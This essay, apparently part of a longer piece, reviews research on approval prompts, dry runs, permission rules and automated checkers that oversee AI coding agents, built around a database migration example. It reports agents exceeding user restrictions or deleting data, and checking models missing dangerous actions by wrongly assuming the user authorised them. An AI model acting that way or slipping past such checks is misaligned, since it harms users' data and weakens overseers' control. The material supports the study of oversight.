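Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and asks permission to send the auditor that file. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so there is no sign of a problem in the request.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, including cases like this one. Half of the requests were harmful. Each volunteer used one of four versions of the approval screen.

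| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, with the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

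Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the combined effect, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, seemed to help further, but with only 20 people per version, that difference could be chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, and in real work such requests would be much rarer and probably easier to miss.

A dry run can show what a command does before anyone accepts the result. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs each command in an isolated environment and lists the files it changed and the connections it attempted. A language model then decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state.

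In one test, the user asked the agent to migrate a database with `make migrate`, a command that also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approving model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

Wu and colleagues also paired each of 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless task that used an identical command. Without the report, the approving model blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless tasks. With the report, it blocked the command in 1.0% of the harmless tasks and 84.3% of the dangerous ones. The experiment doesn't show how well people would use such a report, but a person who read only the command couldn't tell the paired tasks apart either.

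A dry run can't undo effects on outside services, so the environment has to block access to those services. The shop would also need a realistic copy of its database. A good request for step 196 might look like this invented example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Command and target | Delete the database `shop_old` on the server `db-1` |
| Dry run on a copy | Removes 41 tables; the website keeps working |
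| Differences | Three orders exist only in the old database |
| What can be restored | Everything up to midnight, from a backup that passed a test restore |
| Plan | Approved on Tuesday, when Fable 5.2 was doing the work |
| Model that wrote the command | Opus 5, after a fallback at step 150 |

An owner who saw only the first row would probably approve. The three orders are a reason to refuse, and the owner should also check whether the work still follows the plan, because they approved it expecting a different model to carry it out.

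Hossain and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient, and checking again if any of them changes. A harness could also tie the approval to the model's name, so that a change of model requires a new check. Nobody appears to have tested whether reviewers catch more mistakes when a request mentions a change of model.

### Gates that the agent cannot waive

Telling the agent to ask before deleting anything works only if the model follows the instruction, and compaction can remove it from the context. Anthropic says that Claude Code itself enforces permission rules, whereas instructions only influence what the model tries to do. A rule can allow an action, require confirmation or deny it, and Claude Code checks the deny rules first. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, deny rules apply even in the mode that skips permission prompts.

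Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority like an untrusted service account's. In the migration, a harness could withhold the delete credential and release it only for one approved command.

Software can also block harmful actions without human review. Hossain and colleagues used software that traced where each file came from and blocked suspicious actions. With a small Llama model as the agent, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs that contained an attack. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104.

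If deletion is delayed, someone who reviews the action afterwards can still prevent a permanent loss. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and recycle bins wherever the task allows them. With a seven-day delay, the command at step 196 would only mark the old database for deletion, and the owner would have a week to notice the missing orders. This works only if the agent can't shorten the delay and somebody checks before the week ends. For emails and payments, the harness would have to hold the action back, as Atomix does.

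The harness can also require approval from two people. Two people looking at the same screen will often overlook the same thing, as will two agents running on the same model, so it is better to give the reviewers different jobs. For example, the owner could confirm that the shop no longer needs the data, while a database administrator tests the backup. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that reviewers should not benefit from the work they approve.

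Requiring two approvers for routine commands would be a nuisance, partly because people disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers rated 125 agent actions and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Automated checks in place of prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it became the built-in starting mode on every plan with version 2.1.283. In this mode, a language model decides whether most risky actions can go ahead.

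The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. Other actions, including shell commands, go through a fast filter that answers yes or no, and anything it flags goes to a slower check that reasons before deciding. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action sound reasonable. If an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user decides what to do, or the run ends if it is unattended.

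Anthropic has published several error rates for auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested it on 128 prompts that deliberately left the target, extent or risk of a task unclear.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real agent mistakes and ordinary work at Anthropic | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
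| Artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| Dangerous commands from the trial with 1,053 testers | 11% | Not published |
| Ji and colleagues, actions that reached the check | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions that changed something | 81.0% | Not published |

The 17% comes from about nine misses, so the true rate for such mistakes could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues chose unusually difficult cases for their spring test, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check. Still, 36.8% of the changes in the test were file edits inside the project, which the check is designed to skip.

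In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. The same mistake could easily happen in the migration, where a model might interpret "Move the shop to the new database" as permission to delete the old one.

Hidden effects are another weakness. In Wu and colleagues' tests, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm under auto mode, compared with 71.6% when every command could run and 6.9% under the researchers' dry-run system. Auto mode and the dry-run system both used GPT-5.6 Luna as the checking model, so Anthropic's own version of auto mode may perform differently.

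Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is consistent with its trial, because an owner who spends 20 minutes examining one deletion is in a very different position from a tester answering a fiftieth prompt. The trial didn't measure how many mistakes such an owner would catch.

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and the overseers must be able to intervene. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the postponed starting dates for high-risk duties. A shop's database migration would not normally be high-risk, but an agent that rejects applicants and deletes their files might be.

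### Do people read rare prompts more carefully?

One argument for fewer reviews is the time they take. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a system that sends a person five actions a day to review with one that sends 500. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers needed 39 seconds per decision when they had a full log. At that rate, five decisions would take about three minutes and 500 would take more than five hours. Calculations in *Oversight Has a Capacity* also suggest that asking for review too often can make an agent less safe, but they are based on a model of a reviewer who gets tired, not on a study of people.

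An automated check also increases the share of human review requests that involve a harmful action. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and the check has the error rates Anthropic reported for real work. Out of 100,000 actions, it would flag 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 400 harmless ones. About one in six of the actions sent to a person for review would therefore be harmful. The other 17 harmful actions would go ahead without review.

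People seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts. They probably reject many plans because of preferences rather than danger, but the rejections show that they read the plans.

However, people may also approve rare prompts without checking them carefully. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions, so a user may see hours of good work before a request that matters. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people wrote programs with an agent that sometimes made a hidden error. They failed to fix 43 of 71 such errors, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

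Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is imprecise, but it suggests that one success may be enough to make people less careful.

Anthropic's trial supports this objection. Testers still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, before they could have tired of the prompts. Showing fewer prompts would therefore prevent only a small share of the mistakes, unless the remaining prompts also worked differently.

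In the migration, the owner could schedule the review of step 196 for a time when they have no other work. The review could require them to enter how many orders exist only in the old database, instead of just clicking "approve". Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Are You Sure?* that warnings should interrupt the work and be easy to verify. In their study, only 8.6% of 303 people noticed that an attacker had manipulated the agents they were working with.

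Operators can also measure how well their reviewers pay attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Operators can test attention more directly by occasionally sending a fake request that a careful reviewer would refuse. If a reviewer approves a fake request to delete the live database, the operator learns, without losing any data, that it shouldn't rely on that reviewer's approval alone.
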